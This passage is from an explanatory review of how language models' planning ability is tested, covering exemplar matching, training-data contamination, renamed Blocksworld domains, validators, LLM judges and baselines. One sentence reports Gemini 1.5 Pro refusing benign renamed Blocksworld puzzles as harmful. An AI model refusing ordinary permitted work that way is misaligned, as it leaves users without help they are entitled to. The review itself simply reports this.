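The placebo exemplars still contained all of their actions, so the OpenAI models could have taken the template from the actions and ignored the thoughts. These models also often failed to follow their own thoughts. The action after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Claude-Opus may have made better use of its thoughts as notes on what to do next. Models tend to write the kind of thoughts that the exemplars contain, so the placebo prompt would have removed those notes. This explanation fits the scores, but nobody has tested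 it directly.

### The published version

The journal version of the study, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*), reaches the same conclusions with more models and a second environment. One base score also changed, with GPT-3.5-Instruct's rising from 44.7% to 50.7%, while its scores for the altered prompts stayed the same. Some prompt changes that had looked like improvements for this model therefore no longer do. Its score when shown failed actions, 47%, is now slightly below its base score, although the text still describes showing failed actions as helping the GPT models.

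The most useful addition is the Act baseline, which uses ReAct's exemplars without the thoughts. A newer version of GPT-4 solved 70% of games with Act and 26.7% with ReAct. GPT-3.5-Turbo also did better without thoughts, at 34.3%, while GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude-Opus did worse without them, at 44% and 43.3%. So the benefit of thoughts that Yao and colleagues found with PaLM depends on the model. The newer GPT-4 still fell to 3.3% when both exemplars came from another task type.

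The second environment, the simulated online shop WebShop, adds little because the scores were too close to zero to show which changes to the prompt matter. Every model scored in single digits with every prompt, compared with 40% for PaLM in the original study. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that choosing shopping requests at random may have removed the similarity between the worked examples and the questions. That is doubtful, because the original prompt used one worked example, buying a deodorant, for 500 varied requests, so there was little similarity to begin with.

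Small changes in wording had larger effects than many of the planned variations. Claude models scored zero with the original prompt, so Bhambri and colleagues added an instruction to give one action at a time with no extra information. This raised Claude-Opus's score above zero but lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's to 1%. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored zero in AlfWorld with every prompt because it wrote explanations before its commands, which the program reading its answers did not accept. The same rule was applied consistently to all models, but GPT-4o's zero measures its failure to follow the format and is almost no evidence of whether it can plan. A comparison between models that uses only one wording can easily reflect how well that wording suits each model.

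### From general methods to close templates

Stechly and colleagues studied the same question in Blocksworld, where they could control the problems more tightly. They tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which the worked examples include written reasoning that leads to the solution. A model that can learn a method from such an example should be able to use that method on any problem it fits.

The study tested several prompts, from very general to very specific, on 261 easy instances. In each instance, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in order. The results table shows the percentage of valid plans.

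| Content of the prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude-3-Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| No exemplars, but a request to think step by step | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Reasoning that would suit any PDDL domain | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Reasoning that would suit any Blocksworld instance | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Reasoning only for building one stack | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |
| Solutions without reasoning, from any Blocksworld problems | 13.7 | 16.4 | 6.1 |
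| Solutions without reasoning, from stacking problems | 18.0 | 15.7 | 8.8 |

Worked examples whose reasoning applies to any PDDL domain, checking whether each action is permitted and describing the state that follows, hardly helped. The Blocksworld method is the familiar one of putting every block on the table before building, while the stacking method only builds. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models succeed only when a prompt is so specific that they can match patterns between the examples and the question.

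The table supports this conclusion only in part. GPT-4 gained about 55 percentage points from the stacking method, but also 47 from the more general Blocksworld method. GPT-4-Turbo did almost equally well with both, and Claude-3-Opus did clearly better with the general one. Exemplars without reasoning worked about as well whether or not they came from stacking problems. Within this easy group of questions, a closer match was not consistently better, and written reasoning helped much more than it did in AlfWorld. But when the researchers tested each prompt on the full range of problems it was meant for, the general methods brought no meaningful improvement.

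The models' dependence on the exemplars was clearest when stack height varied. The exemplars showed stacks of two and three blocks, while the questions required stacks of up to 20. Under every prompt, accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew, even though the stacking method is the same at any height.

Part of this decline could come from occasional errors in single actions. If a model gets each action right with probability q, independently of the others, a plan with n actions is valid with probability qⁿ. A stack of three takes four actions and a stack of 20 takes 38. With q = 0.97, the success rate would therefore fall from 89% to 31% even if the model used the right method throughout.

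Stechly and colleagues tested this explanation with arithmetic. Five models correctly answered all 118 possible one-step problems of one kind, but GPT-4-Turbo still could not solve long expressions made from such steps when given chain-of-thought exemplars. The researchers inferred that the models could carry out the steps but had not learned the method. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because a model may make mistakes in a long calculation that it never makes on a single step. GPT-4-Turbo did go well beyond its exemplars on a simpler task, tracking which side of a coin was up as people either flipped it or left it alone. The exemplars had at most three such steps, but the model's accuracy stayed above 90% until the problems reached 31 steps.

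### A matched-exemplar control

Both studies changed several things at once. In AlfWorld, swapping the exemplars also removed commands, and in Blocksworld the prompts differed in length and in the amount of reasoning they spelled out. A matched-exemplar control is a pair of prompts that differ only in whether the exemplars are of the same task type as the question. For heating tasks in AlfWorld, it could look like this:

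| Feature | Matched prompt | Unmatched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 heating tasks | The same 100 tasks |
| Number of exemplars | 2 | 2 |
| Length of each exemplar | 12 actions | 12 actions |
| List of all commands, with exact wording | Included | Included |
| Layout and style of reasoning | Identical | Identical |
| Task type of the exemplars | Heating | Cleaning |

The success rate with matched exemplars minus the rate with unmatched ones measures how much the match contributes. A third prompt, with the command list but no exemplars, shows how much of the remaining success comes from the unmatched exemplars. If a model scores 80% with matched exemplars, 75% with unmatched ones and 20% with none, the exemplars help mainly in ways that don't depend on a template for that task. If the model instead scores 20% with unmatched exemplars, nearly all of the exemplars' benefit depends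 on the match.

The two cleaning exemplars might be worse than the two heating ones. Researchers can guard against this by using every pair of exemplars with every task type, which gives 36 combinations for AlfWorld's six types. Each pair is then matched once and mismatched five times, so its quality affects both sides of the comparison. Corrêa and colleagues avoided close matches altogether in their study of frontier models by taking the exemplars from other domains.

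### Format, and how people learn

Defenders of worked examples can reply that the examples also teach format, so a model may fail without them even if it knows how to solve the problem. The AlfWorld results make this a serious objection, since one unrecognised command can spoil a good plan. Stechly and colleagues also found that examples with errors helped almost as much as correct ones on two simple tasks, scoring 96.8% against 98.9% on coin flips and 48.2% against 51.1% on joining the last letters of words. The models evidently did not need a correct demonstration of those tasks. Including a command list in both prompts answers most of the objection about format, because the model no longer needs the examples to learn the vocabulary.

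The format of the examples can also hurt performance. *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, compared prompts with three examples, which showed only final answers, to prompts with none. The examples helped most models answer questions and summarise, but made results in mathematics and science notably worse. The researchers suspect that seeing only final answers led the models to skip the reasoning they would otherwise have written. On planning problems, *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) found that models given chain-of-thought examples often imitated the examples' style but still reached wrong solutions.

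Reasoning models may need exemplars less, since they write out their steps at length anyway. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in altered versions of everyday situations, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 answered every question correctly without exemplars and 88% to 98% correctly with them, depending on the version. A prompt without exemplars is therefore no longer necessarily the harder condition, so a test of a current model should include such a prompt. However, *Absurd World* does not test planning, and the result does not show how a reasoning model would respond to matched and unmatched plans.

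Another reply is that people learn from close examples too. Textbooks often place a solved problem just before a set of similar exercises, and nobody concludes that students who need it can't reason. This is a good argument against treating any benefit from examples as a sign of failure. However, a teacher who wants to know whether students have understood the method will also set problems that look different. A person who has seen someone heat a potato and put it on a table could presumably put a cold potato there, but GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell to 0% at that step. Neither Verma and colleagues nor Stechly and colleagues gave people the same prompts, so it is unknown how much people and models differ.

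Success with matched exemplars, which show the same type of task as the test, may be all that matters to someone building a household robot that only heats food. A researcher can report that success if the claim specifies the exemplars, as in "the model solves heating tasks after seeing two solved heating tasks." To claim more broadly that the model can plan in AlfWorld, the researcher also needs its score with unmatched exemplars.

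## Could the model have seen the problem before?

A model can copy a plan from its training data as well as from the prompt. The training data is contaminated if it contains the test problems, their solutions or close equivalents. Researchers can change the examples in a prompt, but they can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so they have to choose test problems that make copying unlikely.

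One experiment suggests roughly how much copying can add to a score. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) gave InstructGPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, one solved Blocksworld problem followed by a different one to solve. It found valid plans for 41 of 600 instances. When the second problem was the same as the first except for the order of its goal conditions, it solved 467, or 78%. The source of those plans is visible in the prompts, but if the solved problems had been in the training data instead, the same score would have looked like an ability to plan.

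### How test problems get into training data

Models learn from text on the web, which includes much of the planning community's material. In their 2026 position paper, Katz and colleagues point out that solutions to public instances of Blocksworld, Logistics and similar domains are available online. A model that has read these solutions can repeat them, but it would still have to solve the problems if it had read only the instances.

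Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Text2World*, tested what GPT-4 had memorised by giving it the first 20 tokens of PDDL domain files and having it write the rest. They measured how much of the output matched the originals in runs of ten tokens, allowing up to four mismatches per run. The average match rate was 0.47 for domains from earlier studies and 0.04 for their own collection. The first figure is hard to explain without memorisation, but a domain file contains only the rules, so a model that can recite it has not necessarily memorised any plans. Hu and colleagues gathered their own collection from public repositories and planning competitions, so GPT-4 may have seen those files in training without being able to recite them.

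When the training data are public, researchers can count how many test problems also appear in them. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) did this for PlanGPT, a language model trained on planning problems and their solutions. In the Visitall domain, where an agent has to visit the cells of a grid, 1,931 of the 6,231 test problems were also in the training set, as were 2,418 of the test problems' 2,419 different starting states.

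### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

PlanBench is a set of tools for testing language models on planning, and it can produce new problems on demand. Each domain needs a PDDL domain file, a program that generates random instances, and a translator between PDDL and English. A planner supplies the example plans, and a validator checks the model's answers. The benchmark has about 26,250 prompts for eight kinds of test. In some tests the model must write a plan, and in others it must judge whether a given plan works or decide what to do after an unexpected change. The first two domains were Blocksworld and Logistics. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities.

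The benchmark's creators have tested successive models on the same 600 Blocksworld instances, although the generator can make new problems. Their paper *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) acknowledges that a fixed set can give only an upper bound on performance. The risk of contamination has grown since then, because Stanford AIMS Lab's *PlanBench* page offers complete prompts, models' answers and judgments of which plans were valid, 11,076 items in all. Other researchers can use these to check published results, but a model trained on them would see correct plans for test problems.

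The benchmark also checks how much models depend on familiar words through obfuscation, which replaces the meaningful names in a task and leaves its logic unchanged. Drew McDermott brought the method to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to test whether the competing planners worked on any domain. In Mystery Blocksworld, the misleading version of Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", and the statement that the hand is empty becomes "harmony". A second version uses random strings of letters and digits. A conventional planner solves the original and both obfuscated versions in the same way.

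Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the plain and renamed versions of the 600 instances. The table shows how many it solved.

| Prompt | Plain names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no exemplar | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| English, one exemplar | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, one exemplar with reasoning | 214 | 54 | not reported |
| PDDL, no exemplar | 106 | 3 | not reported |

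Without an exemplar, GPT-4 solved 35% of the plain instances and almost none of those with misleading names. Feedback from the validator helped it solve 41 of 50 plain instances it had failed, but only 5 of 50 with misleading names. The study attributes GPT-4's successes to pattern matching, since reasoning from the rules should still work when the names change.

The drop probably occurred because the familiar words had let GPT-4 draw on a large amount of text about stacking things and about Blocksworld itself. It doesn't show that GPT-4 had memorised these particular instances, which came from a random generator. GPT-4's training text also mostly ended before PlanBench came out in 2022. Drawing on related text is a weaker form of recall than repeating a stored solution, but a test with plain names cannot distinguish it from working out a plan from the rules.

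### The same test on o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released preview versions of o1, an early reasoning model, and the PlanBench team repeated the comparison. Without exemplars, the best of ten conventional models, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain instances and 0.8% of those with misleading names. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher scores for o1-preview, also without exemplars.

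| Test set | Instances | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 56.6% | 97.8% |
| The same, misleading names | 600 | 19.1% | 52.8% |
| The same, random names | 600 | 3.5% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 200 | not tested | 94% |
| Logistics, random names | 200 | not tested | 52% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | not tested | 23.6% |

The team made new random names for this test in case o1's training data included the published misleading names. Nobody could have trained a model on strings that did not yet exist, and 224 valid plans of up to 16 steps are too many to be lucky guesses, so o1-preview must have worked out at least some plans from the stated rules. Its accuracy still fell by about 60 percentage points when the names changed.

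Part of that loss may come from the prompt format rather than the names. The prompts with random names gave the whole task in PDDL, while the other prompts were in English. GPT-4 had solved only half as many plain instances in PDDL as in English, so the fall from 52.8% to 37.3% doesn't isolate the effect of the names. The larger problems, which needed plans of at least 20 steps, kept the familiar names, and o1-preview still solved only 23.6% of them.

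A second study from that autumn, *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), replaced names with arbitrary symbols in two other domains. GPT-4 solved none of the renamed problems, and o1-preview solved some, but fewer than with the original names. Each domain had about ten problems, so one more success would raise a score by about ten percentage points. The study therefore confirms that renaming lowers scores but doesn't establish by how much.

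All of these results are history. Corrêa and colleagues found that newer frontier models lose less when the names change.

### Does renaming test planning or reading?

The argument for obfuscation is that a plan depends only on the rules, not on what the words usually mean. If the prompt states that "attack" requires "harmony" and specifies what "attack" changes, it contains all the information needed to plan with that action. Renaming therefore removes cues that a planner should not need.

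Katz and colleagues object that uninformative or misleading names can create ambiguity for a language model, so these domains may not measure planning reliably. A conventional planner treats names as labels, but a language model has learned what "attack" means and has to ignore that meaning. In an extreme case, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery Blocksworld prompts on the grounds that an answer would be harmful. The refusal is evidence of how Gemini reacted to violent words, not of how well it plans. People might also do worse with misleading names, but the human result that Valmeekam and colleagues compare with GPT-4's (39 valid plans from 50 participants) comes from ordinary Blocksworld.

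Misleading meanings cannot be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4 did no better with random strings, which have no meaning to ignore. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati also added to the prompt a translation back into ordinary Blocksworld terms. If the words had been the only problem, GPT-4 should have returned to about 35%, but it reached only 10%. It could presumably translate the words and could sometimes solve the plain problems, but it mostly failed to do both in sequence.

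Another experiment separates understanding the task from finding a plan. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved none of 100 Mystery Blocksworld problems when it wrote the plans itself. When it only had to write the problems in PDDL for a planner to solve, 70 led to correct plans. GPT-4o could therefore read many of the renamed descriptions accurately enough to restate them. But restating a strange word takes less understanding than reasoning with it over several steps, so the objection still partly holds.

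A high score with new random names is much more informative than a low one because it rules out that the model depended on familiar words. A low score could come from weak planning or from difficulty with strange text. Researchers can narrow down the cause by using several sets of names, including short invented words that are easy to copy, and by keeping the prompt format the same. They should also include a condition in which the model is given a translation of the new names, as the PlanBench team did.

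A method that still works when the names in a problem are changed can fail when the problem changes in another way. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), models that translated problems into a formal language handled renaming well. Adding constraints to the renamed problems reduced performance by two thirds or more for all four models and both translation methods.

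### Different names, same problem

Obfuscation changes names on purpose, but random generators also do it by accident. Here are two Blocksworld instances that a generator could produce.

| | First instance | Second instance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Red is on blue; blue and green are on the table | Green is on red; red and blue are on the table |
| Goal | Blue on green | Red on blue |
| Plan | unstack red from blue, put down red, pick up blue, stack blue on green | unstack green from red, put down green, pick up red, stack red on blue |

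The two instances have different text, so a program searching for duplicates would keep both. But they are isomorphic, meaning that a consistent change of names turns one into the other. If red becomes green, blue becomes red and green becomes blue, the first plan becomes the second.

Researchers who train a model on planning often generate a large set of problems and split it at random into training and test problems. When the problems are small, this leaves almost nothing new in the test set. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, which gives 156 pairs of a start and a different goal. Each pair has six versions that differ only in the names of the blocks, so there are only 26 distinct problems. If a random 80% of the 156 go into the training set, the chance that a given test problem has none of its five other versions there is less than one in a thousand. A model could score almost 100%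 by finding one of those versions and changing the names in its solution.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld instances that were separate from their 600 test instances. They don't report checking for isomorphic pairs across the two sets, which are likely in problems this small. That would have made a high score much harder to interpret, but it hardly matters here because the trained model solved only 122 of the 600.

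Katz and colleagues recommend splitting training and test problems by structure, for example by training on problems with few objects and testing on problems with many. They warn that even this can fail if the researcher limits the length of the plans. Suppose the training problems have 3 to 7 blocks and the test problems have up to 20, but no plan is longer than ten actions. Each move takes two actions, so a plan can move at most five blocks, and at least 15 blocks in a 20-block problem stay where they are.

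A problem can get larger without requiring a longer plan. The same four actions would still solve the first instance in the table if it had 17 more blocks that stood on the tabletop and did not appear in the goal. The extra text might confuse the model, but the model would not have to plan any further ahead. Even the shortest solutions to the 110 larger problems in the o1 study take 20 to 40 steps, so those problems do require planning further ahead.

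### From the Game of 24 to Countdown

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. For example, 1, 2, 3 and 4 give (1 + 3) × (2 + 4). The puzzle became a popular test after Yao and colleagues used it in 2023 for Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model proposes several next steps, rates them and continues from the most promising. They took 1,362 puzzles from the website 4nums.com and tested on those numbered 901 to 1,000. *ReasonBENCH* still used the same hundred puzzles in December 2025.

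*Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) notes that the data set doesn't include solutions, so a model that had read only this list would not have seen the answers. But solutions could be elsewhere on the web, and researchers can't avoid this by writing new puzzles. There are only 1,820 ways to choose four numbers from 1 to 13 if order doesn't matter and repeats are allowed, and the 1,362 published puzzles are all the solvable ones.

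Countdown removes this limit by allowing other targets and longer lists of numbers. In *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging*, Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan (2025) proved that the general game is NP-complete and described how to generate new instances. They then ran three open models on the scraped puzzles and on new Countdown puzzles with four numbers. These are the percentages of puzzles solved with Tree of Thoughts. "Any of five" means that at least one of five attempts succeeded.

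| Model | Game of 24, any of five | Countdown, any of five | Game of 24, average | Countdown, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 90 | 40 | 48 | 12 |
| Qwen | 83 | 28 | 47 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 77 | 20 | 28 | 4 |

The scores also fell when the models answered directly or reasoned step by step without a search. On longer lists of numbers, all three methods scored below 10%. Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan suggest that the models did well on the scraped puzzles partly because they might have seen those puzzles in training.

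Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the puzzles also differ in difficulty. The new puzzles tend to have targets that few combinations of the numbers reach, while 24 is an easy target with many factors. The direct answers are also evidence against simple memorisation, because a model that had memorised a solution should be able to write it down at once. In five direct attempts, Qwen solved only 6% of the scraped puzzles and Llama 7%. DeepSeek solved 38%, so recall is more plausible in its case. For Qwen and Llama, familiarity with the game may matter more than memory of individual puzzles. Someone who knows that 3 × 8 and 4 × 6 make 24 can quickly judge which steps look promising, but that knowledge doesn't help when the target is 437.

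A fairer comparison would match each scraped puzzle with a new one that has the same number of solutions and uses numbers of similar size. Any remaining gap would be better evidence of contamination.

### Equivalents in the training data

Developers usually try to remove test problems from their training data by searching for matching text. This misses problems that ask for the same thing in other words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They counted a training item as equivalent to a test item if learning to solve the first would be enough to solve the second.

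They searched 1% of the text from the main training phase and all the data from later phases. They found equivalents there for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The filters that developers commonly use, combined, removed about 11% of the CodeForces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

The team then tested whether equivalents raise scores. They wrote four equivalents for each item in half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. They mixed these into 10,000 training examples, at the rate they had estimated for equivalents of a single test item in the Olmo data. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half of MuSR than the same models trained without the equivalents. The models had not been trained on equivalents of those items,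 so they must have learned something about that kind of problem.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The rate of equivalents was realistic for each item, but equivalents of MuSR items made up 5% of the training mixture, which is a lot for one benchmark. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the comparison model got worse during training. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, equivalents barely helped. Equivalents of MBPP items also improved scores on another programming test, so the models had learned something more widely useful.

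Isomorphic Blocksworld instances clearly fit Spiesberger and colleagues' definition of equivalents, although their study did not test a planning benchmark. If planning problems behave like MuSR, a model trained on many Blocksworld instances will do better on new ones, even if none is a copy or an equivalent of an instance it has seen. The model would have gained a real skill, but one limited to Blocksworld.

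### Choosing safeguards

Katz and colleagues agree that tests have to withstand memorisation, and they prefer new instances from generators to harder, more realistic tasks, which they warn often have no clear standard of correctness and mix planning with other skills. The argument for realistic tasks is that models are now trained on so much of the web that contamination is inevitable, so researchers should give up on clean test sets. Generators exist for more than 60 PDDL domains. For other domains, *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* (2026) describes a method in which a language model writes the generator as a Python program. The method runs the program at many problem sizes, reports any violations of the domain's constraints to the model for correction, and then picks a version that produces legal, varied instances.

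Evaluations should score new problems from the training domains separately from problems in new domains. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) does this for models trained on 40,000 examples. It tests them on 1,000 held-out problems from the ten training domains and 500 problems from two domains that were not in the training set. An average over all 1,500 would hide a model's failure to plan in the two new domains if it did well in the other ten.

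Each safeguard blocks a different kind of recall.

| Safeguard | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh instances | Repeating a published solution to the same instance | Adapting the solution of an isomorphic instance; long practice in the domain |
| New domains | Practice with that domain's rules | Resemblance to a familiar domain under other names |
| Renaming with new random names | Relying on familiar words | Recognising the structure behind the names; low scores caused by confusing text |
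| Structure-aware splits | Isomorphic problems in the researcher's own training and test sets | Anything the model learned before the researcher trained it |

Combining them closes most of these gaps, but none of them rules out a general method, such as first putting every block on the table, which works no matter how new the names are or how long the plan is.

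## How should a plan be graded, and what should the model be compared with?

Fresh test problems are of little use if the grading is wrong or there is nothing to compare the score with. Planning researchers have dealt with both issues for decades, especially at the International Planning Competition, where the organisers run every planner on the same unseen problems with the same hardware, time and memory. In *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Katz and colleagues ask people who work on planning with language models to adopt these practices. They set four priorities:

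- Specify the planning problem clearly.
- Whenever possible, grade answers in a way that others can check independently.
- Compare the method with strong, relevant baselines.
- Test on varied problems of increasing difficulty, with safeguards against memorised answers.

### What a validator checks

The best-known validator is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox developed it for the third competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). A validator takes the domain file, the problem file and a plan. For each action, it first checks that the action exists and that its objects are of the right type. It then checks the preconditions against the current state. If they all hold, it updates the state by deleting the statements that the action makes false and adding those it makes true. After the last action, it checks whether the goal holds.

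Here is that process applied to the invalid three-block plan from the first section, where A and B start on the table and C starts on A.

| Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| unstack C from A | C is on A; C is clear; the hand is empty | All true. The hand holds C, and A is clear |
| put down C | The hand holds C | True. C is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| pick up A | A is on the table; A is clear; the hand is empty | All true. The hand holds A |
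| stack A on B | The hand holds A; B is clear | Both true. A is on B, and B is no longer clear |
| pick up B | B is on the table; B is clear; the hand is empty | B is not clear, so the plan is invalid |

Validators can have bugs too. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that VAL could confuse a statement about objects named OA and OB with one about objects named O and AOB, because both pairs of names contain the same letters in the same order. They used this bug to construct invalid plans that VAL accepted. VAL also rejected some valid plans and crashed on 111 competition instances. Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote their own validator and used a proof-checking program to prove that its core follows the definition of a valid plan. The competition problems did not trigger the false acceptances, so such errors are probably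 rare. Running a second validator is still a quick precaution, since VAL took less than a second on every plan in their results.

A more common risk comes from a grader that the researcher writes as part of the task code. Katz and colleagues warn that such a grader may not check whether every action is allowed, and they name Tree of Thoughts as work with this weakness. For the Game of 24, *Tree of Uncertain Thoughts Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2023) counts an answer as a success if it uses each number exactly once and equals 24. Taken literally, that rule would accept 5² − 1 × 1 = 24 for the numbers 1, 1, 2 and 5. Squaring is not one of the game's four operations, and these numbers have no solution without it. The code may well be stricter than the stated rule, but readers can't tell without seeing it. A separate validator that takes its list of actions from the domain file avoids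 the problem.

### Language models as judges

Some researchers ask a language model to grade the plans instead. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how consistent such a judge is. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini grade the same GPT-5.4 plans three times. The highest and lowest success rates differed by 12 percentage points on a meeting-planning task and by 6.8 points on average across seven tasks.

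This inconsistency is enough to make many comparisons unreliable. On the meeting task, GPT-5.4 alone scored 85.3%, and a system that combined it with a conventional planner scored 81.3%. Regrading could easily reverse that order. Checking for inconsistency also misses any mistake that the judge makes every time.

La Malfa and colleagues argue that a model that can't solve a task may be unable to recognise a correct solution. This doesn't always follow, since checking a plan is much easier than finding one, but a judge still has to track the state through every step, and models often make mistakes there. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four older OpenAI and Google models that acted one step at a time. In one set-up, a second copy of the model, the critic, reviewed each action before the first copy took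 it. Actions with unmet preconditions ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. The critic also rejected so many proposals that 15% of attempts ran out of steps, compared with 0.6% without it.

The critic could not look up the current state, and newer models may well be better judges. But when a task's rules are written in PDDL, there is little reason to use a model to judge plans, because a validator gives an exact, repeatable answer with very little computation.

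Comparing each plan with a single reference answer can also misgrade plans. In Google's Natural Plan benchmark, La Malfa and colleagues found calendar problems that had several correct answers but only one reference answer. In the trip-planning problems, the reference answers count a day of travel as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only in the city of departure. GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% on the trip-planning problems, and Google's Gemini-3-flash scored 98.4%. A gap this large between two capable models probably reflects how they count days more than how well they plan.

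### Valid plans and cheapest plans

A validator can check a 40-step plan by testing each action's preconditions, applying its effects, and confirming that the final state meets the goal. Proving that the plan is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. If ten actions are possible in each state, there are 10³⁹ sequences of 39 actions alone. Planners can avoid examining most of them, but the problem is PSPACE-complete in general, and no known method is fast on all such problems.

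Planners that guarantee a lowest-cost plan often use A* search. At each step, A* extends the partial plan with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. If h never overestimates, the first complete plan that A* selects has the lowest possible cost, because completing any other partial plan would cost at least as much. If h can overestimate, A* no longer guarantees a lowest-cost plan.

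In the competition's optimal track, the organisers disqualify planners that return a suboptimal plan. Katz and colleagues go further and call it meaningless to measure how often a planner finds an optimal plan if it doesn't guarantee one. That seems too strict. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used tasks small enough for an exhaustive search to find the shortest plan, and 83% of their models' successful plans were that short. It is useful to know that these plans usually had no extra steps, even though this doesn't make the models optimal planners.

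### Coverage and the quality score

The simplest score is coverage, the number or share of instances solved with a valid plan. It works well for optimal planning, where all accepted plans for an instance are equally efficient. When any valid plan is accepted, a wasteful plan raises coverage as much as an efficient one.

The competition therefore uses a quality score as well. For each instance, a planner receives C*/C, where C is the cost of its plan and C* is the lowest cost anyone is known to have achieved. It receives 0 if it finds no valid plan. The total score is the sum over all instances. Suppose two models try the same three instances:

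| Instance | Best known cost | Cost of model A's plan | Score of A | Cost of model B's plan | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 10 | No valid plan | 0.00 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Total | | | 2.00 | | 1.85 |

Model B has better coverage, solving three instances to model A's two, but model A has the higher quality score. Someone who needs a plan every time would choose B, and someone who pays for each step might choose A, so a report should include both numbers. It should also list the best known costs. If another planner later solved instance 2 at a cost of 8, B's score there would drop from 0.50 to 0.40 even though its plan had not changed.

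### Fair baselines

A baseline is the method that a researcher compares the model with, and it should perform the same task as the model. If the model only has to find a valid plan, A* is a poor baseline because it spends most of its time proving that no better plan exists. The model could look faster just because its task is easier. A fair baseline would be a planner that also looks for any valid plan, such as greedy search, which always continues from the state that seems closest to the goal.

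The baseline should also be strong. Katz and colleagues point out that the popular planner Pyperplan is a teaching tool and unsuitable for comparisons. Corrêa and colleagues use much stronger baselines, comparing frontier models with competition-winning planners.

An evaluation should report the planner's settings as well as its name, because Fast Downward, the most widely used planner, can search for optimal plans or for any plan, depending on its settings. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a good example of a full description: Fast Downward with lazy greedy search, two named heuristics (methods of estimating the distance to the goal), equal costs for all actions, and limits of 30 minutes and 30 GB of memory per instance. It also states that the language model had at most five rounds to repair its output.

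Some tasks call for a different baseline. The order in which someone fills in a Sudoku doesn't matter, so the natural comparison is with a constraint solver. La Malfa and colleagues put the Natural Plan tasks in this group too.

A comparison can also be unfair to the model. Planning software often removes facts that never change, such as the map of a game, after preparing a problem for search. The planner no longer needs these facts, but a model prompted with the software's output would have to plan without the map.

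If the claim is about a prompting method or an agent, the most important baseline is the same model with a plain prompt. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, GPT-4o found valid plans for 57.5% of solvable tasks with a plain prompt, 77.5% when it reasoned step by step first, and 42.5% with Tree of Thoughts. As an agent that acted one step at a time, it reached at most 40%, although it could have worked out the whole plan before acting. With only 40 solvable tasks, none of the differences between prompting methods was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, reporting only the agent's 40% would have hidden the same model's higher score with a plain prompt.

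### What did the result cost?

Katz and colleagues ask for every score to be reported with all the resources used to get it: time, memory, model calls, retries and tools. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a plain prompt and lowered the success rate for three of the four models. They used their own implementation of the method, and a better one might do more, but the lack of any clear gain is hard to overlook given the extra tokens.

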